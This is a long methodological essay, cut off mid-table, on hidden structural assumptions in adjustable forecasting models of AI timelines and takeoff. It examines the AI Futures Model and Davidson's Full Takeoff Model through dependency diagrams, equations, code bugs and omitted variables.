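# Hidden structural assumptions in adjustable models of AI progress and risk

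## Parameters, structure and endpoints in AI forecasting models

An AI forecasting model is a set of equations, or a chain of probabilities, that turns assumptions about AI development into a date, a length of time or a chance of harm. Timeline models compute the date by which AI will reach a stated level of ability. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) is a well-known early example. Takeoff models compute how long AI will take to get from one level of ability to a much higher one. The AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, does both. Threat models trace the paths from a hazard to a harm and compute how likely the harm is. Joe Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, for example, multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps that end in catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes such work as combining scenario building, which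 maps the causal path, with risk estimation, which quantifies it.

Many of these models come with a web page where visitors can enter their own numbers. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the research institute Epoch AI, presents one for the Full Takeoff Model, which underlies Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI wrote the code. One motive is openness. Epoch AI wanted its *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, to let economists and AI researchers argue about the path of automation with the assumptions in plain view.

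Another motive for making a model adjustable is to find out where people disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training can look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If two such people each enter their own values into a shared model, they can see which number makes their answers differ. This works only for disagreements about values the model lets them change. Someone who thinks the model omits the most important factor cannot express that objection by adjusting its parameters.

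### The basic terms

A parameter is a number in the model that the user can change, such as a growth rate or a probability. The structure is what stays the same whatever numbers the user enters. It consists of the list of variables, the equations that link them, and the endpoint, which is the event or threshold whose date or probability the model estimates.

Functional form, the type of equation that links two variables, is part of a model's structure. An exponential equation multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. A logistic equation looks similar at first, then levels off at a ceiling. Early data often fit both, so the choice between them can rest on judgement and still make a large difference to a forecast twenty years out.

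The choice of endpoint can matter just as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart because the questions named different endpoints, not because respondents assumed different growth rates.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a model's numerical values, while structural uncertainty is doubt about whether its variables, equations or endpoint are right. Other fields have made this distinction for decades. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) attributes structural uncertainty to the limited ability of a model's equations to represent the real world, and parametric uncertainty to the limited accuracy of the input data. A glossary for health researchers, *The use of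 mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, explains that parameter uncertainty can be studied by varying the inputs, and structural uncertainty by comparing models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues write that experts contest both parameters and structure when assessing catastrophic risks from AI, and that most existing work handles the doubt through narrative rather than explicit probabilities.

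Four quantities turn up again and again in AI models, and each has some structure built into it.

Effective compute is the computation that goes into training an AI system, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If researchers find algorithms that reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, every FLOP counts for ten. Davidson breaks the quantity down like this:

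effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add, which makes effective compute convenient to forecast. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that maintains the AI Futures Model, pointed out in a 2026 update that effective compute needs an underlying measure of capability. To claim that new algorithms do the same job with half the computation, forecasters need some way to tell that it is the same job. The group also increasingly doubted that a single number for training compute can represent capability at all.

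An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the tasks take skilled people. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Estimates of coding uplift vary a lot. The AI Futures Project cites a study by the evaluation organisation METR that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, a range METR thought too low because of who chose to take part. It also cites an April 2026 internal survey at the AI company Anthropic, with an average of 4. This is a disagreement about the value of a parameter, so a model can accommodate it well by letting users set that value with a slider.

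Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, though modellers place the start and finish differently. Davidson measures from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them, and calls the 20% "fairly arbitrary". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI, which is roughly where Davidson's period ends. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the length of takeoff under one definition from a "three-year takeoff" under the other.

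### The right date from the wrong structure

An invented example shows why the distinction matters in practice. Take a model with a single variable, effective compute, which must rise 10,000-fold before AI reaches the endpoint. Write *g* for the yearly growth exponent, the number of factors of ten that effective compute gains each year. Since 10,000 is four factors of ten, the wait in years is

T = 4 / g

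At 10x a year, *g* is 1 and the wait is 4 years. At 3.6x a year, *g* is about 0.56 and the wait is about 7.2 years.

Now suppose that the real world has a second necessary ingredient, say a training method that nobody has invented yet, and that it will arrive in year 12 whatever happens to compute. Suppose too that effective compute really does grow 10x a year. There will be enough of it by year 4, and the endpoint will still not arrive until year 12. The true equation is

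T = max(4 / g, 12)

A modeller who has good reasons to expect a wait of about 12 years, but can adjust only the growth slider, can produce that forecast by setting growth to about 2.15x a year. This makes *g* one third, and four divided by one third is 12. The headline forecast is then correct, but problems arise when somebody uses the model to work out what would happen under different conditions.

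| Change | Wait in the tuned model | Wait in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 12 years |
| Double the yearly growth exponent | 6 years | 12 years |
| Halve the yearly growth exponent | 24 years | 12 years |
| Second ingredient arrives 4 years sooner | No way to enter it | 8 years |

If a government used the tuned model to judge a limit on computing power that halved the growth exponent, it would expect a 12-year delay and get none. The model has no slider for the one change that would move the date. Tuning the parameters can therefore reproduce a headline date while the model still responds wrongly to interventions, and the matching date does not reveal this error.

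Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, give a definition that exposes the trick. They write

Z = f(X) + δ

where Z is the true value of the quantity someone wants to predict, f(X) is the model's output, and δ is the structural error: the gap that remains when the model runs on the *true* values of its inputs. The true growth rate in the example is 10x a year. Run on that, the one-ingredient model gives 4 years, and the structural error is therefore 8 years. Setting growth to 2.15x made the visible error vanish only by putting a false number where a true one belonged.

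Ordinary fitting can hide structural errors without anyone intending it. *On the concept of model structural error* explains that modellers can usually assess only the total error in an observed output, which combines errors in the inputs, structure and measurements. Statistical methods that treat these errors as a single additive term let them compensate for one another.

Structural errors hidden by calibration can appear when a model predicts types of data it was not fitted to. *Model uncertainty* (2005), a groundwater study, built three models on different interpretations of the same geology and calibrated each against measured groundwater levels and streamflows. The models disagreed most about the types of data that had not been used in calibration. This is a concern for AI timeline models, because questions about untried policies also fall outside the fitted data. Forecasters of fully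 automated research have even less to calibrate against than hydrologists do, because there are no past cases.

The two columns of the table differ in a causal claim about which variables the date depends on. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks partly because modellers have to make such claims explicit to build one. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which events depend on which, with a probability for each event given the events that feed into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical method, do-calculus, for working out from a causal diagram what a deliberate intervention would change. Its results can be wrong if the diagram is wrong, and a network with no node for the second ingredient would repeat the mistake in the table.

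A model's structure affects real estimates as well as invented ones. The 10,000-fold figure is Davidson's best guess for how much more effective compute AI would need to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Davidson first divided that distance, four factors of ten, by an average speed of half a factor of ten a year, and got 8 years. Modeling human investment more fully, with bottlenecks that the simple division ignored, lengthened the estimate to about 12 years. Letting partly automated research speed up further progress then shortened it to about 5. All three estimates use the same distance but different equations.

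### Why the line between parameter and structure is relative

The obvious repair to the invented model is to add the missing ingredient. Call its arrival date *s* and write

T = max(4 / g, s)

Now *s* is a parameter like any other, and setting it to zero gives back the old model. Users can address what was a structural objection by adjusting *s*. But the larger model makes structural assumptions of its own. It assumes that compute and the missing method are both necessary, so no amount of compute can substitute for the method. It also assumes that *s* is independent of *g*. If plentiful compute helps researchers find the method sooner, *s* should fall as *g* rises, and the model will be wrong to treat them as independent.

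A choice of functional form can be made an adjustable parameter in the same way. For example, a model could multiply the growth exponent by a factor *r* each year, starting from half a factor of ten a year. With *r* equal to 1, growth is exponential and the 10,000-fold rise takes 8 years. With *r* at 1.2, growth accelerates and the rise takes a little over 5 years. With *r* at 0.8, the yearly gains shrink and total only two and a half factors of ten, so growth never reaches the endpoint. Adjusting *r* covers these three different views of the future, but the model still rules out a trend that runs steadily for five years and then stops abruptly, or one that stalls and later picks up again.

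DeGennaro, Urban and colleagues (2018) applied this idea systematically to fluid simulations in *Model Structural Inference using Local Dynamic Operators*. They wrote the unknown equation as a weighted sum of simpler terms, so that each rival equation corresponds to a different set of weights. Uncertainty about the equation then becomes uncertainty about the weights, so established methods for parameter uncertainty apply.

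To write the model as a weighted sum of terms, the researchers had to assume that what happens at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings, and that the same rule holds everywhere and at all times. They also had to choose which terms to include, and they chose ones that suit fluids. Even then, there could be too many weights to explore without further constraints from known physics. AI forecasters have no comparable body of physics to guide their choice of terms.

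Published AI models often make a structural assumption adjustable by adding a switch. Users of GATE can turn on a module in which investors are unsure how much computation is needed for automation, or one in which investors undervalue the wider benefits of research. Each switch changes the equations, but GATE still omits data as an input to AI development and still treats algorithmic progress as a single dimension. Epoch AI's guide to GATE accordingly describes its outputs as conditional forecasts, which depend on the model's specification as well as on the parameter values.

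Whether an assumption is structural depends on the model and its version, because an assumption that is fixed in one release can be adjustable in the next.

### What a Monte Carlo spread leaves out

Most modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation instead of publishing a single date. The computer draws a value for each parameter at random from a chosen range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the result as a distribution of possible outcomes. Epoch AI drew 10,000 sets of values for the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

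Every run uses the same equations, so the spread of results measures uncertainty about the parameters but not about the equations themselves.

In the invented example, running the one-ingredient model a million times with growth rates drawn at random between 3.6x and 10x a year gives only results between 4 and 7.2 years. The true answer is 12 years, so more runs would only give a smoother picture of the wrong range. Extending the growth range down to 2x a year would produce some waits of 12 or 13 years, so the results would include the right answer, but for the wrong reason. The model would still respond to a limit on compute as the tuned one did.

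Strong and colleagues found this problem in a model that health officials might use to judge whether having doctors prescribe exercise is worth the cost. They ran the model 100,000 times with varying inputs and got an average net benefit of £247 per person treated, with a 95% interval from a loss of £315 to a gain of £1,002, and a 77% chance that the programme was worth its cost. Every run assumed that heart disease, stroke and diabetes occur independently of one another in a given person. The 77% is therefore conditional on neither this assumption nor any other in the model's structure distorting the result. Strong and colleagues warn that readers may think such a figure reflects all the uncertainty about costs and health.

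Monte Carlo methods can account for some uncertainty about a model's structure if the modeller first expresses it as a parameter. PBL's *Toolcatalogus*, a guide to uncertainty methods from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes a "switch parameter" that selects among several model structures, with a probability for each, and notes that analysts rarely use Monte Carlo this way. The AI Futures Project does something similar by taking a weighted mixture of three methods for estimating how much effective compute full automation of coding requires. The mixture accounts for uncertainty about which of the three is best, but not for methods left out of it or faults in the parts of the model that all three share.

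Modellers who know that their equations leave things out tend to adjust the output by hand. Davidson adjusted the simulated results by eye, mainly to allow for sudden jumps in ability that the model could not represent and for delays in training and deploying AI that it ignored. The median barely moved, from 2.9 years to 3, but the tenth percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the ninetieth rose from 12.5 to 20. The wider range reflects Davidson's judgement about what the model missed, and running more simulations would not have produced it.

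## Listing a model's fixed assumptions

Hand adjustments like Davidson's can correct only for omissions the modeller already knows about. Someone examining a model from outside has to find the omissions first. Its page of sliders is the wrong place to start, since everything there is adjustable by design. A more useful routine has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of which variables depend on which.
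2. Write out the equation behind each arrow.
3. Read the code where it might differ from the published description.
4. Set inputs to extreme values and look for odd results.
5. Ask which outcomes no combination of settings can produce.

The first two steps require only the model's documentation. The third requires the source code, and the fourth requires a working copy of the model. The fifth is mostly reasoning, informed by the findings from the earlier steps.

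The AI Futures Model is a good test of the routine because it is hard to understand quickly. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in it. Kwa had already summarised the model on the forum LessWrong and found it very complex.

### The dependency diagram

The model tracks the leading AI company, whose human workforce and stock of compute each follow a preset path over time. The company divides its compute in fixed percentages between training models, running experiments and running AI coders. The model calculates everything else, including research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

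| Quantity | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Effective compute | Training compute, software efficiency |
| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Effective compute |
| Coding labour | Human coders, compute for AI coders, share of tasks AI can do, effective compute |
| Experiment throughput | Coding labour, experiment compute |
| Research taste | Human researchers, effective compute |
| Research effort | Experiment throughput, research taste |
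| Growth of software efficiency | Research effort, software efficiency so far |

These rows form a loop when drawn with arrows. More effective compute improves AI coders and research taste, which increases research effort. More research effort raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute again.

A diagram makes missing variables and arrows easier to spot than equations do, because each equation looks complete when read alone. Here, no arrow leads back to the workforce or the compute stock, so even very large AI profits in a simulation would not lead the company to buy more chips. METR notes that Epoch AI's GATE does include such feedback from the wider economy. Data is also missing, because the modellers assume that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

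The diagram needs a date because the structure it shows can change between releases. In the first release, software improvements took effect as soon as researchers found them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the training run as a separate stage, so a company now has to train a new model before benefiting from an improvement. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecasts.

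The same diagram covers all three of the model's stages because the formulas do not change between them. The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace the company's whole coding staff. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's research taste and can do all AI research without people. The length of the second stage depends largely on how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic and how fast it improves.

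In the third stage, AI improves itself until its abilities level off at the assumed limits of intelligence. The model includes several milestones along the way. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts on almost every cognitive task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is ahead of the best humans at virtually all such tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

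### The equations

An arrow shows that one quantity affects another, but says nothing about how. In slightly simplified notation, the main equations are these:

E = K × S

f = A / (1 + (M / E)^v)

L = (∫ G^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X = (α C^(0.65q) + (1 − α) L^(0.5q))^(1/q)

R = T × X

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

In the first equation, E is effective compute, K is training compute and S is software efficiency. The second gives f, the share of coding tasks that AI can do, as a logistic curve in the logarithm of E with ceiling A, steepness v and midpoint M.

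The third equation combines the human and AI labour on each task, G, into total coding labour, L. The exponent ρ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Its default is −2, which allows only a little substitution. If AI does half the tasks at no cost and the human coders all move to the other half, the equation gives 2.8 times the original coding labour. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the figure is about 32. With no substitution at all, as Kwa's simpler model assumes, the figures would be 2 and 10, although a diagram would look the same under either assumption.

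The fourth equation combines coding labour with experiment compute, C, into experiment throughput, X. The exponent of 0.5 on L means that a hundred times as much parallel labour counts as only ten times as much. The exponent q is slightly negative, about −0.155, so neither coders nor compute can fully replace the other.

Research effort, R, is throughput multiplied by research taste, T. The model puts the median human researcher's taste at 1 and, in its first release, the taste of a researcher in the top 0.1% at 3.7, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI's skill, measured in these standard deviations, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste if the pattern continued that far, though the model also applies limits that slow the rise. The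 modellers have a survey with twelve responses suggesting that the pattern roughly holds among humans, but a survey can't test it beyond the human range.

In the model, AI replaces every researcher it surpasses, and the company's research taste is the mean taste of the remaining researchers, human or AI. Using the mean is questionable because it does not capture how a few exceptional people can set the direction for a whole laboratory. The modellers intended to try a different kind of average but ran out of time.

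The last equation sets how much harder progress gets as software improves. The percentage growth rate of software efficiency is R / S^β, where R is research effort and S is software efficiency. If β is 0.5, a company needs 10 times the research effort to maintain the same growth rate once its software becomes 100 times as efficient. If β is zero, the required effort does not increase.

The timelines model for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, in effect set β to zero. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, the growth rate of software efficiency permanently doubled too. The model had no β slider, so nobody could have found this assumption by looking for one. The modellers had not realised they were making it, and they corrected it in the AI Futures Model. That correction, together with lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, moved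 their forecast to a date about two years later.

### The code

Published equations usually leave out implementation details, such as how the program fills in values between two known points or what it does before the simulation starts, and some of these details affect the results. For example, the newer model gives lower estimates of early AI assistance. About half of that change came from fixing a bug in how the *AI 2027* program interpolated between present-day AI and a superhuman coder, and the other half from dropping an interpolation method that was too optimistic about the years in between.

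The AI Futures Model also contained a shortcut. It calculated how much effective compute lay behind recent gains in AI's time horizon by simulating a world in which humans did all the research. This was harmless while AI contributed almost nothing. Once AI began to speed up research, effective compute grew faster than in the simulation, so the program underestimated how much of it lay behind each gain and would have predicted AC too early. The AI Futures Project removed the shortcut in August 2026, in a list of minor code changes.

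Milestone definitions are also worth checking, because a program needs a definition it can calculate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses a more specific definition, calculating when AI coders using 5% of the company's compute would be as productive by themselves as the present human coders would be without AI. The verbal definition doesn't mention the 5%. For SAR, the model compares the AI's research taste with that of a team whose members are all as good as the top researcher.

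### Extreme values

The ceiling on the automation curve is a good candidate for an extreme setting. Its default is 105%, so the curve passes 100% of coding tasks as it approaches the ceiling. METR calls the number somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose the steepness v is 0.5 and the midpoint, where AI does about half of all coding tasks, stays the same. With a ceiling of 105%, effective compute has to rise 400-fold from the midpoint before AI can do all coding tasks. With a ceiling of 101%, it has to rise 10,000-fold, and with a ceiling of exactly 100%, no amount of effective compute is enough.

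The AI Futures Project defends a ceiling above 100% by arguing that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That view is reasonable, but it assumes that full automation is possible, and no similar argument supports the exact figure. How much the figure matters depends on how the user estimates the effective compute needed for AC. If the estimate comes from time horizons, the ceiling mostly changes the path towards an amount already chosen, whereas if it comes from coding uplift, the curve helps determine that amount.

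Extreme settings can also expose connections between distant parts of a model. One user changed the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of time horizon gets, which supposedly affects only the first stage. Raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 2.7 years to more than 4. As a check, the modellers compared two runs. With the parameter at 0.99, AC came in January 2040 and ASI in March 2044, a takeoff of four years and two months. When they restored the parameter and instead lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months, the takeoff was equally long, with AC in December 2039 and ASI in February 2044.

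The parameter lengthened takeoff mainly by delaying its start. In the preset path, compute grows more slowly by 2040 than it does today, so a late takeoff has less new compute to draw on. One of the modellers added that the slope of the automation curve could also play a part. According to METR, the parameter can move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049, so its effect on the length of takeoff could be large. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, has doubted that later takeoffs would be slower, because companies would by then have accumulated enormous amounts of compute, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

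### Outcomes no setting can produce

The earlier steps examine what is in the model. The last step is to think of a future that some informed person considers plausible and try to make the model produce it.

Sometimes algebra settles the matter. Suppose that compute and coding labour stop growing and only research taste still improves. Let *m* be the number of doublings of taste that come with each doubling of effective compute. Research effort then rises as S^m, and the growth rate of software efficiency as S^(m − β). Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β, which was true in 38% of simulations with the original parameters of Eli Lifland, another of the modellers. Each doubling of research speed takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

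b = 2^(β/m − 1)

As long as β and *m* are positive, *b* is always more than one half. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes more than six months, whatever the user enters. Someone who expects each doubling to take a third as long as the last cannot enter that. The modellers acknowledge this limit, though no slider shows it. It does little harm, since infinitely many doublings would still fit into two years if each took half as long as the last.

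A more serious exclusion concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a longer wait usually think that AI would first need things from outside the field, such as data from other kinds of work. The model has a parameter for the distance between SAR and TED-AI. Raising it makes the step longer, but the progress still comes entirely from AI research, so no setting makes TED-AI wait for something like the results of a five-year medical trial.

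Modellers often reveal such gaps when they adjust results by hand. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model at the AI Futures Project, thought it made some takeoffs too long because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. Halstead capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. Both adjustments belong on the list of fixed assumptions.

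Forecasters can update a model on an unlikely outcome by keeping only the simulations that produced it, unless the model's assumptions make that outcome impossible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their earlier forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. Some simulations did reach it, so they could make a new forecast from those runs alone. They could not determine whether the parameters or the modelling was wrong.

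### The list for the AI Futures Model

The table sets out the main fixed assumptions that these steps turn up. Several have a parameter that loosens them without removing them.

| Fixed assumption | Type | Parameter that loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| The workforce and compute stock follow preset paths | Variable | None makes them respond to AI progress |
| Data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress | Variable | None |
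| Effective compute alone determines what AI can do | Variable | None |
| AI research needs two skills, coding and taste | Variable | Taste at AC changes their relative levels |
| Automation of coding follows a logistic curve | Combination | Ceiling and steepness change its shape |
| Any two coding tasks substitute for each other equally well | Combination | ρ changes how well |
| Labour and compute move between coding tasks without friction | Combination | None |
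| Parallel work by humans and AIs loses force at the same rate | Combination | The exponent on coding labour, for both together |
| A company's taste is the mean of its researchers' taste | Combination | None |
| Software progress gets harder at a steady rate | Combination | β changes the rate |
| AC must match human coders using 5% of compute | Endpoint | None that changes the definition |
| TED-AI lies further along the path of AI research | Endpoint | The distance above SAR |
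| Dates assume the fastest technically feasible development | Endpoint | None; users can represent some slowdowns as less compute |

The entries marked "None" deserve the most attention, but the partial entries are easier to overlook. A user who moves the ρ slider may think the model now reflects their view of substitution, even if they actually object that some tasks are far harder to substitute for than others.

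### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the whole economy. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three equations that calculate the output of goods and services, of hardware research and of software research. These equations belong to the same family as the coding labour equation above. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity (how much output a given set of inputs yields). The results determine how much capital, compute and automation are available in the next time step, while labour and total factor productivity follow preset paths.

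This model has the feedback that the AI Futures Model lacks. As AI becomes more useful, people invest more in it. Once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending accelerates.

The published medians are 2045 for AI that can automate all cognitive tasks and 3.6 years for takeoff, both conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. Davidson's report gave 2.9 years for takeoff, so anyone quoting a figure from the model should record its version and settings.

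Two of the parameters describe how hard automation is. The first is the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, with a best guess of 10^36 FLOP. The second, the gap, is the ratio of that amount to the effective compute needed to automate 20% of the tasks. Davidson's figure for the gap is 10,000, so automating 20% would take 10^32 FLOP.

A critic of the model tested a seemingly harmless change, raising the estimated compute needed for the hardest tasks a thousandfold while leaving the estimates for easier tasks alone. This meant raising the requirement for full automation to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7, which kept the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32. In the model, the investors' wake-up then came about two and a half years *earlier*. When the critic started from Kokotajlo's estimates instead and made both full and 20% automation harder, wake-up still came earlier.

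The explanation was in the code. From the two parameters, the program calculates the requirement for each level of automation as

requirement = top / gap^(p/7)

where *top* is the requirement for full automation and *p* is a fixed number for each level: 0 at 100%, 4 at 50%, 7 at 20%, 8.5 at 10%, 9.5 at 5% and 10.5 at the very start. It fills in the levels between these by interpolation. The critic's change therefore has these effects:

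| Share of tasks automated | Requirement at best guess (FLOP) | Requirement after the change (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| Start | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

The program uses one gap to stretch the whole range of difficulty in both directions from the 20% mark, so it cannot make the hard tasks harder without also making the easy ones easier. Every requirement below 20% falls, and the requirement at the 6% that triggers the wake-up falls about tenfold.

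A dependency diagram would not have revealed this fault, because the arrow from the gap to the level of automation is correct. Epoch AI published an analysis of which parameters matter most, which it called superficial, but even a thorough one would not have covered the exponents, since they are not parameters. The front page of the repository for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* carries the warning "I don't recommend looking at the code right now," but the code is public, so the critic could trace the fault.

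The critic then rewrote this part of the program so that every requirement below 20% is a fixed fraction of the 20% requirement. At Davidson's best guess, the fractions reproduce the original numbers almost exactly. After the change to 10^39, the date of wake-up no longer changes, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

A second test, in the opposite direction, assumed that a clever trick would take AI from 20% to 100% automation with hardly any more compute, so that the gap was close to 1. In the original program, this assumption delayed the wake-up by three years and brought full automation forward by a little over one year. In the rewritten version, the wake-up date did not change and full automation came 3.4 years sooner. The fixed exponents therefore changed the date of full automation by more than two years in this test.

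Davidson commented on the critique before publication and defended the original design. He argued that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they are probably close together below it too, other things being equal. This is plausible, and the critic conceded that the rewritten version has the opposite defect of allowing no connection at all. But the critic also pointed out that the gap is a separate parameter because tasks might bunch together differently at different levels. Adding a second gap for the range below 20% would let users decide how the two ranges are related.

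The original exponents are also hard to reconcile with Davidson's report, in which he expected the gap between 1% and 20% automation to be at least roughly as big as the gap between 20% and 100%. At the program's best-guess settings, the first gap is a factor of less than 100 and the second is a factor of 10,000. When the critic adjusted the rewritten program to match Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years sooner.

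Omissions that have a suggested workaround need the same scrutiny. Davidson recognised that automation might create new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and suggested that users could allow for this by lowering the substitution parameter and counting the new tasks in the requirement for full automation. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on when full automation arrives, since a later date leaves more time for new tasks to appear. Users would need a forecast of the economy to choose an input for the model that is supposed to produce that forecast. This objection seems right, so new tasks should stay on the list of fixed assumptions.

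The critic's last objection was to a general lesson Davidson drew from the model, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. In the model, widening the gap while holding everything else fixed makes AI useful sooner, so investment rises sooner and progress speeds up. But whatever slows takeoff in the real world may affect other parameters too. If takeoff is slow because some tasks are hard to automate, AI labour may also be a poorer substitute for the human researchers who still do those tasks.

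To represent this, the critic widened the gap to 10^7, lowered the substitution parameter for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switched off the option to replace some of an AI's training with more computation when running it. Takeoff became slower and full automation came *later*, with its requirement still at 10^36. Davidson's lesson therefore depends on the parameters being independent, which is a structural assumption even though every number involved has a slider. The AI Futures Model does include a correlation between how fast coding ability and research taste improve. For any adjustable model, the list should record which parameters move together and which the modeller has left independent.

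## Finding missing variables and feedbacks

Users of an adjustable model can question any number that has a slider, but they can easily overlook a variable that the modeller left out, because it has no slider. A sensitivity analysis will not reveal the omission, because it ranks only the parameters already in the model. A good fit to past data can also hide the omission.

It helps to restate a missing variable as a setting. Leaving a variable out has the same effect as including it and fixing its value or tying it to another variable. For example, leaving out a training stage amounts to setting training time to zero, and leaving out data amounts to assuming that data always keeps pace with the variables in the model. Asking whether zero is a reasonable training time is much easier than asking what the model lacks.

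### Where to look

The inputs to the real process are a good place to start looking for missing variables. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report on whether current trends can last until 2030, covers training and inference compute, investment, data, hardware and energy. In the AI Futures Model, investment, hardware and energy matter only through the company's preset compute path, and data has no variable of its own. That doesn't make the model wrong, but an examiner can ask about each of these four inputs.

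Following a single improvement from idea to use can also reveal time-consuming steps that a list of inputs might miss. A researcher has an idea, somebody codes an experiment, the experiment uses compute, and somebody interprets the result. The company then trains a new model with the improvement, and that model helps with the next idea. Following this path would have shown that the first release of the AI Futures Model left out the training step.

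Rival models are another source of missing variables. The Full Takeoff Model of 2023 already included compute for experiments and diminishing returns to research. The timelines model for *AI 2027*, published two years later, omitted both, and both turned out to matter. A modeller's stated limitations are as useful as the list of variables. Davidson acknowledged in his 2023 report that the Full Takeoff Model ignored delays in training and deploying AI. The AI Futures Project added a training stage to its own model more than three years later.

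Comparing models can't reveal an omission they all share. GATE leaves out data, for example, although Epoch AI treats data as a major input in *AI in 2030*. Modellers also borrow from each other. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland says that the AI Futures Model treats research effort in a similar way to Davidson's model. The fact that two models include the same variables is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

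An examiner can also ask what would stop the process or speed it up, then look for a number in the model that each possibility would change. According to Epoch AI, the most credible reasons for a break in current trends are changes in how society coordinates AI development (such as tight regulation or a turn in investor sentiment), shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how companies produce AI (such as substantial automation of research). In the AI Futures Model, automation of research changes a great deal, but the user can represent a chip shortage or a fall in investment only by typing in a lower compute path.

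Asking this question also reveals obstacles that people might not think of as inputs. Halstead has suggested that AI's judgement and alignment (how well its aims match its users' aims) could be the bottleneck to fully automating coding. If they improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill can't substitute for them, growth in coding uplift will slow. The AI Futures Model cannot represent this directly because it derives all of AI's abilities from effective compute.

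Missing feedbacks are harder to find than missing variables because the quantities at both ends may already be in the model. The AI Futures Model includes both experiment throughput and research taste, but AI's research taste depends only on effective compute. One reader objected that researchers acquire taste by running experiments and seeing the results, and that their taste goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, research taste should also depend on experiment throughput. Adding this dependence would probably slow takeoff in simulations where experiments are scarce.

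### Five years between two models

The AI Futures Project's comparison of its April and December 2025 models shows how much omissions can matter. Both models can be used to forecast when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. An SC is an AI that is as productive as a company's coders would be if all of them were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. SC is a more demanding milestone than AC, which the newer model emphasises, but using SC for both models keeps the endpoint the same.

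With every parameter at Lifland's median, the older model gave January 2027 and the newer one December 2031. The modellers attributed the difference of about five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for growth in time horizon | 1 year | Parameter |
| Diminishing returns to software research | 2 years, together with the next two rows | Structure: missing feedback |
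| Correction of the interpolation bug | Included above | Bug |
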